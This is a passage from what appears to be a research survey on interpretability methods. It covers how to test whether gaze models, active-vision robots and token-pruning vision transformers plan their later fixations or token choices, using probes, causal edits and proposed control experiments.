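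A patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally takes the value from a run with input 3 and inserts it into a run with input 1. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(2,1,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times1+1=3$. The patch appears to succeed perfectly, although it did not change the unit that carries the input. It used variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

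Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in the language model GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must name the right one of two people. Patching one direction inside a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network cannot read, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the model's residual stream, the main channel between layers, held up much better, with a reduction of 140.7% before the same kind of check and 127.5% after it. (A figure above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

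In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The check is easy enough to be worth running whoever is right about the word "illusion". In a gaze model, one would remove any part of the edit that has no direct effect on the policy or the next memory update, then test again. Makelov and colleagues also recommend patching at bottlenecks. The 2014 model's memory is a bottleneck, since everything the model keeps from earlier glimpses passes through $h_t$, so patching there is less risky than patching the inner layers of a policy head.

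Edits also tend to change more than their target. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this in the language model BERT by editing its representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, then checking the result with separately trained probes. Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property. Selectivity, used here in a different sense than earlier for probes, measures how little the edit changed another property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

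| Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, writes the other value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear, writes the other value (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Linear, erases the value (INLP) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

These are the scores in BERT's last layer, at each method's best setting. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports a newer method with perfect completeness and better overall reliability in most of its tests, so newer methods may reduce this trade-off. For gaze, the BERT results favour writing a new location over erasing the old one. AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers and differ mainly in that AlterRep writes a new value while INLP erases the old one.

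A high selectivity score is not enough, however. For a property with probabilities $p$ before the edit and $p'$ after it, Canby and colleagues compute

$$s=1-\frac{\tfrac12\sum_i|p'_i-p_i|}{\max(1-\min_i p_i,\ \max_i p_i)}$$

The belief edit that shifted 0.02 of probability from cell 2 to cell 5 would score $1-0.02/0.86$, or about 0.98, even though it changed both of the myopic agent's looks. A better safeguard is to feed the beliefs decoded after the edit into a myopic rule. If the rule predicts the new scanpath, the trial is not evidence of planning.

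An edited memory may also be unlike any the network produces naturally. Grant and colleagues, whose distance check the previous section described, warn that some effects of an edit appear only in certain contexts. In one of their small networks, an edited state produced the intended class when another input was below 0.75, but a third class when it was above that. Without the edit, the input would have had to reach 1 to produce the third class. Similarly, a gaze edit could produce the intended second fixation but then distort the third, or the final answer. Recording the whole episode on many kinds of image would help to catch this.

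They also trained the editing method to produce states close to the average natural state with the desired properties. On an artificial task, this cut the mismatch between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits remained more than 99% accurate. They caution that a smaller mismatch reduces the risk of hidden routes but doesn't eliminate it.

To use this approach for gaze, a researcher would need naturally occurring memories that encode nearly the same beliefs about the image but different plans. Near ties could provide them, because a small change in belief can reverse the order of the planned fixations. If the first three of the six cells hold 51% of the probability, a planner that discounts later rewards should look at cell 2 and then cell 5, but if they hold 49%, it should look at cell 5 first.

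### Could a real plan survive the edit?

A failed edit is also ambiguous, because another part of the network may compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer in the language model Chinchilla 7B caused another layer to increase its effect to compensate. Earlier work had found similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that they were due to dropout, which randomly disables units during training. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

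If someone erases a planning gaze model's planned second fixation, the model can recompute the same location from its beliefs. Writing in a different location reveals the recomputation, because the probe's reading should jump to the new location and then drift back over the following updates. In that case, holding the edit for longer, or editing every layer that contains the location, should have more effect than a single change.

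The size of the change also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats deleting a component as one dose among many. Setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average are different doses, and some doses fall outside the network's natural range. Varying the strength of a gaze edit could show whether compensation begins with small, natural changes or only with extreme ones.

The network may also use a different copy of the information. Most of the models in *Where's the Plan?* took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so editing only the line break would have missed the copy they used. A null result in a gaze model is therefore convincing only if the same edits succeed in an agent built to store its plan and the researcher has tried editing every part of the memory that the policy can read.

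## What changes when the agent also acts on the world?

A robot that is about to pick up a cup often looks at the cup first. If a probe predicts that look two fixations ahead, the robot's memory may contain a plan to look at the cup, or only a plan to reach for it. A test for planned fixations in an agent that moves has to separate these two kinds of plan. A model that only classifies images doesn't have this problem because it has no movements to plan.

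### Gaze and movement in game-playing agents

In *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) adapted the 2014 attention model to play video games. After each glimpse, their agent outputs a game action and the location of its next fixation. A separate network with its own LSTM produces each output. Both networks receive the glimpse's features, and the location network also receives the glimpse's coordinates.

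The agent learns with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. Actions and fixations have separate PPO losses, but both losses use the same estimate of how much better than expected the game went, so training can therefore credit a fixation for points scored later.

In Pong, the agent averaged 19.8 points out of a possible 21, the same as a comparable agent that received the whole screen. An agent that looked at random places averaged −20.2. In Space Invaders, the agent scored 544 with learned gaze and 467 with random gaze, a small difference given how much the scores varied between runs. Even in Pong, the learned gaze mostly stayed near the middle of the screen, with the paddles in the blurred surroundings. An agent's score can therefore depend on where it looks even when the game doesn't require much of a sequence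 of fixations.

The location network never receives the game action or the action network's memory, so an edit to that memory can change the gaze only by changing an action and thereby what appears on the screen.

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, introduced SUGARL, in which movement and gaze share a visual encoder but have separate output heads. In the main Atari version, each head scores its own options, and the gaze head chooses among 16 window positions. The value of a movement $a$ and a look $\ell$, given the observation $o$, is the sum of the two scores:

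$$Q(o,a,\ell)=Q_{\text{motor}}(o,a)+Q_{\text{gaze}}(o,\ell)$$

Because the scores add, the best look is the same whichever movement the agent makes at that step. The two choices can still be correlated, since both depend on the same observation.

Both heads learn from the same reward:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{game}}-\beta\bigl(1-p(a_t\mid o_t,o_{t+1})\bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a separate network, given the views before and after a movement, assigns to the movement the agent actually made. The agent loses reward when its views don't reveal how it moved. Without this penalty, the agent's score fell from 0.81 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 is the score of an agent that receives the full screen. But the penalty also encourages the agent to look at whatever its own movements affect, which makes gaze and movement harder to separate.

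*CR-Eyes* (2026) uses SUGARL to model how people look around while playing Atari games. Its agent can also pause the game to look around without moving, and an experimenter could collect the looks it makes during these pauses.

### Gaze in recent robots

In *Eye, Robot*, Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm with a camera that swivels like an eye. The network that controls the arm learns by copying human demonstrations. The network that controls the eye learns by PPO, without demonstrations of where to look. Its only reward is for how closely the arm network's predicted path matches the demonstrated one.

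When the robot put a towel in a bucket, its gaze switched from the towel to the bucket during the grasp, depending on the state of the arm. In another task, experimenters moved a shelf while the robot carried an eraser to it, and the eye followed the shelf independently of the arm. So the gaze doesn't simply copy the arm's motion, but following a visible shelf doesn't require planning a later look.

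The successor, *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), has a simpler gaze controller. A small trained network selects an object from a short list, with the robot's sensed pose as its only input, and a separate network points the two simulated eyes at that object. In simulation, every trained policy looked at the first object before grasping it. The gaze then moved to the second object in three of the tasks and stayed on the first in two.

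The selector has no memory in which to store a later look. As the robot moves, its new pose leads to a new target, so a probe that could predict the robot's future poses could also predict many of its future looks. An exception occurred during parts of a marker-capping task, when the robot looked at a pencil pouch it wasn't handling, apparently as a fixed reference point.

*FoveaVLA* (Chen, Zha and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot model whose gaze is a detailed crop from a fixed camera's image. The model outputs 16 movements and a box for its next crop. The robot carries out eight of the movements, then takes the crop and runs the model again. Both outputs come from the same internal representation, but neither is an input to the other. The model learns the boxes from annotated demonstrations, in which each box encloses the gripper, the object and, for many actions, the place where the object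 should go.

To predict where that box will be eight movements later, the model needs information about where the gripper will be, so finding the future crop in the shared representation would be weak evidence of a separate gaze plan. The future crop is also only the next one (lag 1), since the model takes no other crop in between.

Some systems output several future views at once. *EgoReveal* (2026) describes a camera arm that receives the current image and its own pose and outputs a sequence of future camera poses, learned from people wearing camera glasses. Researchers can see this sequence, so they could use such a system as a positive control for probes. But this would not show that a later view influences the choice of an earlier one.

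Wang and colleagues also built AdaptiveNN into a robot model, where it cut the computation needed to run the model by a factor of four to six. AdaptiveNN can make several fixations on one camera frame, so a researcher could study a sequence of fixations while the scene stays still, though those fixations might still depend on the robot's next movement.

### Separating a gaze plan from a movement plan

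A researcher can first test for a separate gaze plan with conditional probing, using the agent's planned movements as the baseline. If adding the agent's memory doesn't help predict a later look, there is no sign of a separate plan.

If it does, the next step is to edit each plan while holding the other fixed. Let $W_g$ be a probe for the later look and $W_m$ a probe for the later movement. The gaze edit $\delta_g$ and the motor edit $\delta_m$ then satisfy

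$$W_g\,\delta_g=\Delta_g,\quad W_m\,\delta_g=0,\qquad W_m\,\delta_m=\Delta_m,\quad W_g\,\delta_m=0$$

where $\Delta_g$ and $\Delta_m$ are the requested changes in the two readings. The table gives the expected results.

| What determines the later look | Edit the gaze plan only | Edit the motor plan only |
|---|---|---|
| A separate gaze plan | The look changes, but the movement doesn't | The movement changes, but the look doesn't |
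| The planned movement | Neither changes | Both change |
| The body's current pose | Neither changes | The look changes only after the body has moved differently |

Changing where an agent looks can show it something that makes it move differently, so researchers should compare movements only until the new glimpse arrives. In a simulator, they can also edit the agent's planned movement but make its body repeat the original movements. If the gaze still goes to the edited destination, it depends on the planned movement, but if it goes to its original target, it probably depends on where the body actually is.

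The two edits work only if the probes use different directions in the memory. If an agent nearly always looks where it moves, the probes may learn almost the same direction. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the shortest edit that changes one probe's reading while holding the other fixed is $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long as it would be without that constraint. At $c=0.95$, the edit is 3.2 times as long and more likely to push the memory outside its normal range. Training and testing should therefore include many episodes in which the agent has to look one way and move another.

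### Atari agents that seem to look ahead

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained on Atari games with soft attention, which spreads weight over the whole screen instead of selecting one location. A convolutional network with its own memory processes each frame. An LSTM produces four queries from its state at the previous step, and each query is compared with every part of the screen. The resulting weights determine how much each part contributes to a short summary, which the LSTM uses to choose an action.

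In Ms Pacman and Alien, the attention weights seemed to scan along paths that the player could take. When a ghost was ahead, the agent's attention moved to another path, or the agent took another path. Mott and colleagues call this "forward planning/scanning" and illustrate it with selected frames and videos. They also caution that attention maps may not fully explain a decision.

These observations fit an agent that checks possible routes before moving, but they don't show that it has planned a sequence of looks. Attention can cover a whole corridor in one step, so the locations have no order. That attention may also be useful immediately, because a ghost in the corridor affects the next move. Since the attention falls on places where the player may go, a movement plan could explain it without any gaze plan.

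Mott and colleagues did intervene in another game, Seaquest, by adding the image of a fish to the screen at a time and place where fish never appeared during training. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it and fired, then turned back and fired again when the fish didn't disappear. This is good evidence that the agent responds to things it attends to. A test of planned attention would instead have to change the representation of a later query before the LSTM produces that query.

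The LSTM's current state determines the next query, so decoding that query is as uninformative as decoding the next fixation in the 2014 model. A probe should predict the query after that, and outperform a probe that uses only the agent's planned path.

### Looking at an object that moves

In a moving scene, an agent may plan to look at an object instead of a fixed place. Suppose a ball is 30% of the way across the image and moves right by 5% of the image's width per step. A look at the ball two steps later should land at 40%. If the ball bounces and is back at 30% by then, an agent still following its plan to look at the ball will look there, and a probe that predicted a location of 40% will be scored as wrong even though the plan didn't change.

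The label should therefore be the object that the agent looks at, with an extra option for looks at no particular object. A probe can't use a fixed list of outputs if the objects change from scene to scene. It can instead score each object $i$ from a vector of its features, $f_i$:

$$\Pr(\text{object } i\mid h_t)=\mathrm{softmax}_i\bigl(h_t^\top M f_i\bigr)$$

The probe learns the matrix $M$ and is similar to the chess probe that scored every square as a possible landing place. If two objects look the same, their features must include something else that distinguishes them, such as their past positions. For a system like *FoveaVLA*, whose crops contain several objects, the label could be the set of objects in the crop.

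*Policy-based Foveated Imaging and Perception* (Xiao, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera system that already separates choosing an object from predicting its location. The system selects an object to view in each of the next 16 frames, and a simple motion model predicts where that object will be. It normally replans after eight frames, so it may never carry out the last eight choices. Those choices would still be useful labels for testing an object probe, because researchers can read each planned object directly even if the system later looks elsewhere.

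A researcher could test whether another agent's plan refers to an object or a place by changing the object's course after the agent forms the plan. The agent must be able to detect the change, for instance in its blurred peripheral vision. Otherwise it will look at the expected place whether its plan refers to the object or the place. The agent's own movement also shifts the view, so place labels need the coordinate corrections described earlier.

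### A proposed experiment with a sign and four doors

A small gridworld could combine these tests. The grid has 13 columns, and the agent sees detail only through a window of 3 by 3 cells. At each step, the window's centre can move up to three columns and any number of rows. Column 7 has a sign, columns 4 and 10 have identical dials, and columns 1 and 13 each have an upper and a lower door.

Each door has a different colour, and the colours change places between episodes. An episode goes as follows:

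1. The window starts on the sign, which shows the colour of the door to inspect. The agent also receives a blurred overview of the door colours, at this step only.
2. The agent looks at either dial. Both show the same light, red or blue.
3. The agent looks at a door, which has a red or blue mark visible only through the window.
4. The agent reports the dial's light and the mark on the door that the sign indicated.

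Meanwhile, the agent's body has to walk two cells left or right to a floor plate. The sign also shows which plate to use, and this is chosen independently of the door. The agent earns one point for each correct report and one for reaching the correct plate.

Episodes must start at the sign because a myopic agent would have no reason to look there. From either dial, the window can reach only the doors on that side. A planning agent should therefore choose the dial on the same side as the indicated door and report the door's mark correctly every time. A myopic agent gets the same immediate benefit from either dial, so it will choose the wrong side half the time and have to guess. It should therefore report the mark correctly in 75% of episodes.

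Both agents would have the same architecture, with several memory updates per glimpse. Training would give the planning agent's fixations full credit for later rewards, while the myopic agent's fixations would get credit only for their immediate reward, as in Hassler and colleagues' training method.

The probe's label is the door the agent looks at on its third look, and its input is the agent's memory after the sign, at lag 2. The table gives the expected probe accuracy for a planning agent that always succeeds.

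| The probe receives | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sign's colour and the overview, using a linear probe | 25% |
| The planned plate | 25% |
| The next look | 50% |
| The memory, if it stores the planned look in a linear form | Close to 100% |

The linear probe on the inputs does no better than chance because each colour appears equally often at each door. Finding the right door requires combining the sign's colour with the overview. The next look reveals which side the door is on, but not whether it is the upper or lower one. The myopic agent's memory might also reveal the door's location, because that agent still has to find the door on its third look. A successful probe would therefore not distinguish the two agents.

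An object probe would be less useful here. The planned object is the door whose colour appeared on the sign, so the probe might only be reading the agent's memory of the sign.

After the agent looks at the sign, the researcher edits either the planned door or the planned plate and holds the other fixed. As in the earlier protocol, the edit doesn't change the decoded beliefs (here the sign's colour and the door arrangement) or the current choice of where to look next, and the agent processes the sign a few more times before moving its gaze. Suppose the agent originally plans to inspect the upper left door.

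| Edit | Planning agent | Myopic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change the door to the upper right one | Looks at the right dial instead of the left one | Doesn't change its choice of dial |
| Change the door to the lower left one | Still looks at the left dial, then at the lower left door | Looks at the lower left door if it chose the left dial and stores the door's location |
| Change the plate from left to right | Walks right, with no change in its looks | Walks right, with no change in its looks |

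Only the edit to the upper right door distinguishes the agents. But a successful agent might not respond to this edit if it had learned to choose a dial from the sign and overview, without using the later look.

The researcher should also train agents on a version of the task in which the correct plate is always on the same side as the indicated door. A probe given only the planned plate should then reach 50%, and an agent could learn to choose the dial on the side it will walk toward. In such an agent, editing the plate would change the next look, but editing the door alone would not. If the method failed to detect this difference, its results on a real robot would be hard to trust.

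## Does choosing tokens inside a vision transformer involve planning?

A vision transformer that selects tokens usually receives the whole image at the start, so it makes no fixations. It could still determine in advance which patches it will stop processing. If we can predict from its fourth-layer activations that it will drop a patch of sky at the tenth layer, does that count as planning?

Whether token selection involves planning depends on what counts as a later choice. In one-pass selection, the image goes through the network once and some layers drop tokens, so a later choice is one made in a deeper layer. In repeated selection, the transformer processes a few patches, selects more and runs again, so a later choice is about where to look next, as in a gaze model. None of the token-selection studies below probes for a later choice and then edits it, so the tests in this section are proposals.

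### How DynamicViT and A-ViT drop tokens

Dropping tokens saves computation because every token in a layer can draw on every other. Cutting 196 tokens to 67 removes about 88% of those pairs. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification*, introduced a network called DynamicViT that makes the cuts in three stages, before the 4th, 7th and 10th of its 12 layers. Each stage works like this:

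1. A small selector network computes features for each surviving token, along with an average over all survivors.
2. From these it outputs a keep score for the token, the probability of keeping it.
3. The model keeps a fixed number of tokens with the highest scores. The rest never return.

With 196 patches and a keep ratio of 0.7 per stage, 137 tokens remain after the first stage, 96 after the second and 67 after the third. This reduced computation by 37% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.8% to 79.3%. Dropping tokens at random for the same reduction in computation gave 77.5% accuracy.

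During training, the selectors sample their keep-or-drop decisions using Gumbel-Softmax, which lets gradients pass through a random choice. The loss combines the classification error, the difference from an unpruned copy of the network, and the distance from the target keep ratios. Because gradients from the final error reach all three selectors and the layers before them, an early layer could learn to store something that only a later selector needs. Like the end-of-run reward in the 2014 gaze model, this makes planning possible but doesn't guarantee it.

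Yin, Vahdat and colleagues (2021), in *A-ViT*, did without a separate selector. Their network computes a halting score for token $k$ in layer $l$ from a single entry of the token's vector:

$$h_k^l=\sigma(5\,t_{k,1}^l-10)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The network adds up each token's scores layer by layer and drops the token once the total gets very close to 1. For example, a token with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25 is dropped after the fourth layer. Training penalises the number of layers tokens use and pulls the average scores toward a chosen depth. In the smallest version, tokens lasted 7.23 layers on average instead of 12, and accuracy fell from 71.3% to 71.0%.

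The running total makes late exits easy to predict. After three layers, the token in the example has reached 0.8, so a moderate score in the next layer will make it exit. A probe that predicts the exit might only be detecting the scores so far.

### Successors that learn from later rewards

More recent methods treat token selection as a sequence of decisions and train it by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-based Token Pruning in Vision Transformers* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assigns one agent to each token, and all agents share the same small network. An agent loses reward for keeping its token. If the transformer classifies the image correctly, the agents also earn a reward that shrinks as they keep more tokens. Each agent bases its decision only on its own token's features, so other tokens can affect that decision only through information that attention has already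 mixed into those features.

He, Chen and Kang (2026), in *DORA*, come closer to the planning policy described earlier. Their system attaches a small actor network to a vision transformer whose weights stay frozen. At each layer the actor decides whether to drop tokens, how many and which ones. Its reward at layer $l$ is

$$r_l=25\,\frac{k_l(L-l)}{L N_0}-a\,(D_l-D_{l-1})$$

where $k_l$ is the number of tokens dropped, $L$ the number of layers (counted from 0) and $N_0$ the initial number of tokens. $D_l$ measures how far the final prediction would move from the unpruned one if no more tokens were dropped after layer $l$, and $a$ sets the penalty for moving it. Dropping 10 of 196 tokens in the second of 12 layers earns 1.17 for the saved computation, while dropping them in the last layer earns only 0.11.

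The actor learns from the undiscounted sum of all these rewards, so it gets credit for an early choice that makes later choices better. He and colleagues point out that tokens may be safe to drop individually but not together. If two patches show the same wheel, for instance, the network may need only one of them. On one standard network, the method cut computation by 38.4% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

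But the actor has almost nowhere to store a plan. Its only direct record of earlier pruning is three numbers: the share of tokens left, the share dropped in the previous layer, and how often it has pruned so far. The frozen transformer learned its features before the actor existed, so if those features predict that a token will be dropped in a late layer, they are what Wu, Morris and Levine call breadcrumbs, useful for classification and only incidentally for choosing tokens. The actor could still work out a later drop while making the current one, so it is worth probing the actor as well.

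*Language-Guided Token Compression with Reinforcement Learning in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same separation in a model that answers questions about images. The model's pruning policy reads compressed codes for the image tokens, and according to the paper, these codes never reach the language model. A plan stored in the language model's activations therefore could not affect the pruning.

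### Why late decisions are easy to predict

Sampling is turned off after training, so the image alone determines every keep-or-drop decision. A probe can in principle predict even the last decision perfectly, because there are no unexpected glimpses or random draws. Labels are therefore cleaner than in a gaze model, but a successful prediction is less informative about planning.

The structure of a transformer makes prediction easier still. Each layer adds an update to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so early features travel forward along what researchers call the residual stream. If $x_3$ is the vector that DynamicViT's first selector receives and $u_l$ is the update from layer $l$, the third selector receives

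$$x_9=x_3+u_4+u_5+\dots+u_9$$

Suppose the third selector scores tokens along a direction $w$, and 60% of the variance in $w\cdot x_9$ comes from $w\cdot x_3$. If the updates are uncorrelated with $x_3$, reading the early vector along the same direction gives a correlation of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, with the late score. No layer had to anticipate anything. (Real selectors are nonlinear, so this is only a sketch.)

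The residual stream also makes an influence on the late decision weak evidence of a plan, because almost any early feature that a late selector reads will influence that decision. An effect on an *earlier* selection would be stronger evidence of a planned drop.

Before editing anything, a researcher can check how much of a probe's success has a simpler explanation, starting with patch position. Rao and colleagues found that tokens near the centre of the image tend to survive, and Yin and colleagues found that they last for more layers, because most ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle.

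The next comparison uses early keep scores alone. In DynamicViT, a researcher could use the first-stage scores of the 137 tokens that survive that stage to predict which 67 will survive the third. About 49% of the 137 do, so guessing would be right about half the time. Including the 59 tokens dropped at the first stage would inflate the result, because they are already known not to survive.

A single early score may be too weak a baseline, at least in multimodal language models that rank image tokens by attention. *LearnPruner* (2026) reports that pruning in shallow layers hurts performance even when more tokens remain, and concludes that attention there is unreliable. *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) cites evidence that attention from text to image tokens fluctuates strongly between layers. *Capturing Token Tendencies for Training-Free Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts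 tokens into those whose attention rises, falls or fluctuates with depth, and uses the changes to decide what to drop. A fair baseline would therefore use all the scores so far and their trend. A probe that outperforms a baseline using only the latest score may have detected the trend.

The strongest control is a network whose late selector was trained separately. It would be a version of Wu, Morris and Levine's gradient test with layers in place of time steps:

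1. Train one network with all three selectors together, so that the third can shape the early layers.
2. Train a second network of the same size with only the first two selectors, then freeze it and add the third.
3. In both networks, predict the third selector's decisions from activations at the first stage.

The early layers of the second network could not have learned features specifically for the third selector. If the predictions are equally good in both networks, carried-forward features are enough to explain them. Clearly better predictions in the first network would suggest that its early layers had learned features for the later decision.

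The second network will probably do well too. *Which Tokens to Use?* (Haurum, Escalera and colleagues, 2023) compared ten token-reduction methods on four datasets and found that the patterns from pruning methods correlate across datasets. Two selectors trained separately might likewise favour many of the same patches. The patterns generally did not stay consistent when the size of the underlying network changed, so the two networks should be the same size.

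### Can depth stand in for time?

In the main experiments of Bush and colleagues, the Sokoban network refined its plan over repeated ticks. A vision transformer has no ticks, and neither does a ResNet agent that they also trained, which runs once per move. Each of the ResNet's 24 blocks adds an update to the previous block's output. Its activations correspond to the same board squares in every layer, much as a transformer's tokens correspond to the same image patches.

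Probes that read one square at a time improved until about layer 10 of this network for box pushes and about layer 16 for the agent's own movements, then got worse. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network first computes how to move the boxes and then what the agent must do to move them.

Edits with the probe vectors worked very well at the first layer, even though the probes were more accurate at later layers. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network forms an initial plan at the first layer and refines it afterwards, so an early change can still spread. In another agent, which had nine recurrent layers that each ran once per move, edits to a box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Someone testing a token selector should therefore try edits at every layer, not only where the probe is most accurate.

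Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary. It comes from one very simple agent, and the edits worked only after the researchers multiplied the probe vectors by 4. For four levels, they also show how the decoded plan forms across layers. By layer 10, the network had a working plan in two of the levels but not in the other two.

Even taken at face value, the result supports only part of the analogy. The ResNet used its layers to prepare moves that it would make after the computation finished, whereas a one-pass token selector would have to use early layers to prepare a choice that a later layer makes during the same computation. A network can apparently use its layers to build a plan, but the ResNet result doesn't show that networks plan their own later processing.

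### Forcing tokens to stay or go

The simplest intervention overrides the decision to keep or drop one token and checks whether the decisions about other tokens change. DynamicViT's first stage keeps exactly 137 tokens, so forcing it to keep the token ranked 138th pushes out the one ranked 137th. A network that had planned how to use a limited token budget should also drop one token when forced to keep another, so this displacement alone is not evidence of planning.

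A better test is to remove a token and check which one replaces it. Suppose patches A and B show the same wheel, and the network normally keeps A and drops B at the third stage. Removing A at the second stage frees one place, which should go to the highest-ranked token that the network normally drops. If B overtakes that token and takes the place, the network has compensated for the loss of A in particular. Removing an unrelated token with a similar score should not raise B's rank.

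This kind of compensation isn't evidence of planning, because the third selector receives tokens that later layers have updated without A, and it may simply be responding to A's absence. A lack of compensation is also hard to interpret, because other tokens may already carry the information about the wheel by the time A is removed. Yin and colleagues note that even unimportant background tokens take part in the early layers, and in the system of He and colleagues a token still takes part in attention in the layer that drops it.

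A test for planning has to change a late decision and check whether the earlier ones change too. This requires a budget that the network can move between stages, and none of these models has one. DynamicViT fixes the number of tokens kept at each stage. A-ViT and the system of He and colleagues penalize each extra layer that a token uses by about the same amount, however many other tokens remain, so keeping one token creates little pressure to drop another.

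A modified DynamicViT could instead have a fixed total for the tokens kept across its three stages. The stages usually keep 137, 96 and 67 tokens, which add up to 300, and the modified network could divide that 300 among them in any way. Suppose it learned to use the usual division for a particular image. A researcher then edits the activations after the first layer so that a probe predicts that 77 tokens will remain at the third stage instead of 67. The table shows how two kinds of network should respond.

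| Network | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves places for the later stage | 132 | 91 | 77 |
| Decides each stage as it comes | 137 | 96 | 67 |

The first row shows only one way to save ten places, and any reduction before the third stage would count. Forcing the *first* stage to keep ten more tokens would be much less informative, because the later stages would have fewer places left whether or not the network had planned.

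The residual stream also complicates these edits, because a vector $\delta$ added to a token after layer 4 is still part of the token when it reaches the selector before layer 10. Suppose the edit raises the late keep score by 0.9, but adding $\delta$ just before the selector raises it by 0.8. Most of the edit's effect then came from $\delta$ being carried forward unchanged.

The researcher can separate the two by adding $\delta$ after layer 4 and subtracting it just before the selector. Any remaining effect must come from what the layers in between did with the edited token. In the 300-place experiment, the same subtraction before the first selector would keep the edit from changing the first stage directly.

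In A-ViT, an edit without this check could be misleading. Raising the entry that sets the halting score would tend to raise the score in every later layer, and these increases would add up in the running total. The token would leave early, as the researcher intended, but only because the edit had changed the inputs to a sum.

### When the transformer requests more patches

When a model selects tokens repeatedly, a later choice can depend on something the model hasn't seen yet, so the tests for gaze models apply more directly. *TORE* (Olszewski, Rymarczyk and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that receives an image in small glimpses. Its first few layers process each glimpse separately and store the resulting tokens. The remaining layers combine all the stored tokens to classify the image.

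A small decoder then reconstructs the whole image, and the model turns the decoder's attention into a map of uncertainty. It sets the map to zero at locations it has already visited and takes its next glimpse where the remaining value is highest. This is a priority map with inhibition of return. No part of it is trained to choose glimpses, and the transformer learned from random ones.

TORE would make a good negative control. Each stored token depends only on its own glimpse and never changes, so it can't record which place comes second. The model also computes a new map after every look. A probe might still predict the second look from the second peak of the first map. An edit to a stored token would last and could move later looks, but only by changing the model's stored information about the image rather than a plan.

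*CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory called a canvas, a grid of tokens tied to fixed places in the scene. A transformer reads from and writes to the canvas several times while processing each glimpse. This model also learned from random glimpses, about a billion in total. The researchers then froze it and trained separate policies to choose among 512 views, each with a position and a zoom level.

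These policies learn only from the immediate improvement in labelling the regions of a scene. After five glimpses, the policy trained with the better of the two methods scored 44.96% on overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 44.65% for a hand-designed rule that picks the most uncertain region at each zoom level. Berreby and colleagues list planning over longer horizons as future work.

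Their other results suggest that the order of looks matters. The model reached a higher peak accuracy when it saw the same 21 views from coarse to fine than from fine to coarse. In the six-cell example, by contrast, looking at cell 2 and then cell 5 found the target as often as the reverse. When order affects accuracy, a policy can gain from planning, though a fixed rule of starting with wide views may capture most of that gain.

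The canvas would suit the lead-up test better than the memory in Hassler and colleagues' model. Canvas positions don't exchange information directly, but glimpse tokens can read from one position and write to another, so an edit can spread across the scene during a single glimpse. Repeating a glimpse to give the edit more time also looks feasible, but only within limits, because the model's accuracy first rose and then fell when it received the same full view repeatedly.

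A researcher would still have to train the canvas and the policy together, using an objective that credits earlier steps for later gains. The original training passes gradients through only two glimpses at a time, so the canvas would be unlikely to learn to store a location for later use.

*Memory-Based Sequential Attention* (Stock and Anderson, 2023) does give every look credit for the final answer. Its model extends the 2014 one by storing each glimpse and rereading all of them with a transformer at every step. However, the reward for looks trains only the network that outputs locations. The stored glimpses contain no plan, so if that network does look ahead, it has to plan again from scratch after each look.

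| Model | What "later" means | What carries over | Credit for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicViT (Rao and colleagues) | A deeper layer | Surviving tokens | Final error, through gradients |
| A-ViT (Yin and colleagues) | A deeper layer | Surviving tokens and a running total | Final error and depth penalty, through gradients |
| He and colleagues | A deeper layer | Surviving tokens and three numbers | All later rewards |
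| TORE (Olszewski and colleagues) | Another look | Stored tokens | None |
| CanViT (Berreby and colleagues) | Another look | The canvas | Immediate improvement |
| Stock and Anderson | Another look | Stored glimpses | Final answer |

None of the three models that take further looks both trains its memory with the reward for looking and credits earlier choices for later gains. DynamicViT comes closest, since its final error trains both the early layers and the selectors, but its later choices don't bring in any new part of the image.

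### Models that crop and zoom while they reason

Some multimodal language models zoom in on part of an image while answering a question. The model specifies a region in its output, and software crops that region at higher resolution and adds the new image tokens to the model's input. GazeVLM's gaze actions work in a related way.

Such a model may write down which crops it will make next. If it writes "I'll check the street sign, then the house number", a researcher has a label for the second crop before the model has made the first. No other model in this section provides such a label. Researchers could compare the text with the crops that follow to measure how often the model does what it wrote.

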